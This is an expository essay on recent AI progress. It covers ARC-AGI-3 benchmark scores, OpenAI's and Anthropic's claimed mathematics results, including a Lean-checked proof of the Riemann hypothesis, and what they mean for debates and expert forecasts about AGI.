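In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of short games without instructions. The player sees a grid of colored cells and has to work out what the few possible actions do and what counts as winning, then get through several levels. The games are relevant to LeCun's diagnosis as well as Chollet's, because a good player has to build a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it, although a grid is much simpler than a physical environment such as a kitchen.

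The score for a finished level is roughly

(actions a person needed / actions the system needed)²

up to a maximum of 1, and an unfinished level scores nothing. A system that finishes every level but takes ten times as many actions as a person would get 1 per cent.

The best score at the release was 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's method of managing context. A long game produces more text than a model can easily handle at once, so the software has to keep some of it and shorten or drop the rest.

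Squaring efficiency makes the rise look more abrupt than it was. If a system finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 0.5 per cent would mean taking 14 times as many actions as a person, and 62.7 per cent about 1.3 times as many. But many of the low scores came from levels that models never finished, so the models did improve a great deal.

OpenAI's context management added 37 points, since the model and the date were the same in both tests. The rise to 62.7 per cent came from better models, since that figure doesn't depend on OpenAI's software. In March, software that researchers at Duke University designed had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent in one game but made no difference in another. OpenAI's software worked across the whole set, so it must do something more general. It seems roughly equivalent to letting a person take good notes. If that is enough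 to close the gap, then the model lacked a better memory, which ordinary engineering could supply.

OpenAI hasn't said enough about Astra's training to rule out a new principle of learning. But nobody has announced one, and known methods with more practice would be enough to explain Astra.

The first ARC test lasted about five years, the second about eighteen months, and the third about six months. Both sides can cite this record. Models started near zero on each new test, even after doing well on the previous one, as one would expect if they are like Sutskever's students who have practiced too narrowly. But developers closed each gap faster than the last. Chollet's condition for AGI has not been met, because he and his colleagues can presumably still think of a fourth test, and ARC Prize made clear that it wasn't calling Astra AGI. If the next test lasted only a few weeks, though, a system's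 lack of general intelligence would matter much less in practice, because its developers could quickly fill any gap.

### OpenAI's mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid one weakness of ARC, because no developer can train a model on an answer that nobody has found. However, a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, corrected him. The model had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

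Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still put AI at about the level of contest problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points. In August an internal version of Astra produced ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens.

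The September result was much more famous and more expensive. OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also been working on it. They alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data, used their ideas, and then spent some $15 million on computing, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster and Alpöge were right, the proof would still be impressive, but it would be poor evidence that the model was original.

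On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. On the rough assumption that each family answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI has not published the failures, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks it should.

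The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to values of s where the sum itself makes no sense. The places where ζ(s) is zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which mathematicians call a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x to x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis limits it to x^(1/2). There are about 2 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, and the two limits there are 10²¹ and 10¹². So a great deal remained to be proved, but nobody had come close to even the weaker limit before. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University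 said a person who had done it would get an instant Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics for people under 40, Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports.

### What mathematicians have checked

Most of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules instead of guessing as a language model does, rejects any step in a proof that does not follow logically. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

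OpenAI supplied Lean proofs, which a computer can check, for about 42 per cent of the main results in its October release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest lack that check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publishing them, because a sign error in one had spoiled the other two, and revised fourteen more. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in or near his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

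Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. In November OpenAI claimed to have settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, an operation that takes up most of the computing in AI. The usual method needs about n³ steps for two n × n matrices, and mathematicians had hoped to get close to n². OpenAI's manuscripts put the true figure at n^2.25. But the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) that the Lean proof of the new lower bound excludes methods that use division, although the manuscript claims to cover them. No independent expert had announced a review of the full claim.

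The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked much better. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, after about six weeks of work with an internal version of Claude. The next day, the organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, jointly certified both the statement and the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a wrong proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers also made sure that the proof relied on no extra assumptions,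 and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error.

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a generalized version, which Jonathan Keating of Oxford considers vastly more important. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has not decided whether to award it to him. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

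### Whether Claude had a new idea

A few days after the announcement, Buzzard said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what the proof was. James Maynard of Oxford, also quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Alpöge had not released a version in ordinary language and didn't understand all of the argument himself.

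He did give a short account of who contributed what, which thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes. He chose the general direction, which was to combine two ideas that already worked together in a much simpler setting. The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov found for a relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a function that is zero at every one of them, and zero many times over. If a polynomial of degree D has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then

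N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

and a larger m gives a tighter limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude then suggested how long the chain should be, namely √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

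Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed already, so much of what was new seems to be the connection between them. Alpöge describes that step as joint work, although he says the suggestion about length was one of tens of moments when Claude left him in awe. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Keating had found that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis mostly combined familiar ideas that nobody had had the courage or foresight to put together. At first glance, he thought the new proof used "completely different ingredients".

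Mathematicians may be able to judge this fairly soon. According to thezvi, by late November Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so more than 99 per cent of the original was unnecessary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that leading mathematicians were starting to understand the argument in early December.

The proof already weakens LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If each line independently had a one in 25 million chance of being fatally wrong, a proof of 17 million lines would have only an even chance of being right. Claude certainly makes errors more often than that. The proof exists because a checker can reject bad lines and the model can rewrite them, which LeCun's formula leaves out.

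Silver and Sutton can claim the result as support, because Lean gave Claude what they say a system needs, a world where it can act and see whether the action worked. But Claude also drew on an enormous amount of mathematics written by people, and Alpöge was struck by how much of it the argument uses. A system that had learned only from experience would have had to rediscover all of it.

Almost all of Sutskever's diagnosis still stands. A model that has practiced on more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime still resembles his first student, however brilliant the result, and nobody has measured how quickly Claude would learn a field it hadn't studied. Results are weaker where answers can't be checked. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that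 models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Original work in mathematics involves more than solving given problems. It also includes building theories and deciding which questions are worth asking. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, Infobae reports. If the mathematicians are right, the model can do more than OpenAI has claimed.

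These results make the dispute about a missing idea less clear-cut. If systems built with known methods can find connections that people missed for decades, they might also find a better way for machines to learn. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything a computer can test conclusively, including improvements to AI. But a proposed learning method is harder to test than a proof. Lean can reject a wrong line at once, while researchers can see the full value of a method like the transformer only after expensive training runs.

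### Whether reasoning models were a new idea

The rise in ARC scores began with reasoning models, and as far as outsiders can tell, the results in mathematics depend on them too. Both sides of the dispute therefore want to cite these models as evidence for their view.

All the main parts of the method were public before o1, including training a model on its own successful reasoning. The basic reinforcement learning formula that Cursor uses dates from 1992, and OpenAI had already applied reinforcement learning to a language model in InstructGPT. To be conceptually new, the method would need a principle missing from this earlier work, and nobody has identified one in the published versions.

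But scaling up the older methods one at a time would probably not have produced the same result. OpenAI greatly increased pretraining for GPT-4.5, which scored about 10 per cent on the first ARC test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released two months later scored 53 per cent. Chollet, who had argued for years that language models could not do such tasks, called o3 a genuine breakthrough. Sutskever told Patel that the change was a move from one type of scaling to another, but added that the word "scaling" becomes ambiguous once someone has found a different way to train a model.

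The fairest description is that reasoning models were a new combination of known parts, which achieved what no single part had been achieving alone. Under the definition used here, that makes them incremental. People who prefer to call them a new idea can do so without disagreeing about any of the facts, but the choice of words changes what follows:

| | If reasoning models were incremental | If they were a new idea |
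|---|---|---|
| What the past two years support | Known methods went from 3 to 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | New ideas are still necessary, and one was enough to change the whole field |
| What "an idea is missing" now has to mean | No combination of known parts will be enough | At least one more idea of about the same size |
| Who can be expected to find it | Unclear, because there has been no recent example | Perhaps a company with products, since OpenAI found the last one |

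Someone in the first column who expects another useful combination and someone in the second who expects another idea may be expecting the same event, so much of the dispute about whether progress is incremental depends on what counts as an idea. Neither column gives much support to the case for a private laboratory. Under the first, the laboratory is looking for a kind of advance that nobody has needed so far, and under the second, it is looking for a kind that a company with customers has already shown it can find.

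The remaining disagreement is about whether more combinations of this kind will produce a system that learns a new job the way a person does. The methods developers have tried so far for learning after release are also combinations, and none has produced such a system.

### What researchers expect

The best-known survey on this question has the same ambiguity. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large society of AI researchers, published it in March 2025. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 per cent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The 475 respondents were self-selected, and about two-thirds were academics. Two people who expected the same future could have answered differently if one took "current approaches" to mean pretraining alone and the other included reasoning models, which were only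 a few months old.

Other surveys have asked when AGI will arrive, which avoids the question of method but not the problem of wording.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI conferences and journals | When unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same researchers, in a separate question | When machines could fully automate every occupation | Even chance by 2116 |
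| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A panel of experts | When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists | 80 per cent chance before 2100, and 2050 if it happens |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events | The same | 2047 if it happens |

The two questions from AI Impacts describe nearly the same thing, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the answers are 69 years apart. The institute's later question sets a high standard for AGI, which has to outperform a professional in the top tenth in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Since one group of people gave answers as far apart as 2047 and 2116 to such similar questions, there is good reason not to read much into the difference between 2047 and 2050.

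These groups expected progress in mathematics to be much slower than it was. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years, and it did so in about three. Tao, too, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. In 2026, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, they gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

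A forecast of 10 per cent isn't wrong just because the event happened, and people remember the forecasts that failed. But if both probabilities had been right and the two events unrelated, the chance of both happening would have been about 1 in 430. The institute has warned that its median expert seems to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks.

Forecasts about jobs, by contrast, have tended to expect automation too soon. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training them. A computer can practice reading scans millions of times with known answers, as it can with mathematics, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, deal with unusual patients and take responsibility for mistakes. Even the researchers who were so wrong about mathematics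 estimated that AI would need 17 years, until about 2040, to have an even chance of being able to wire a new house.
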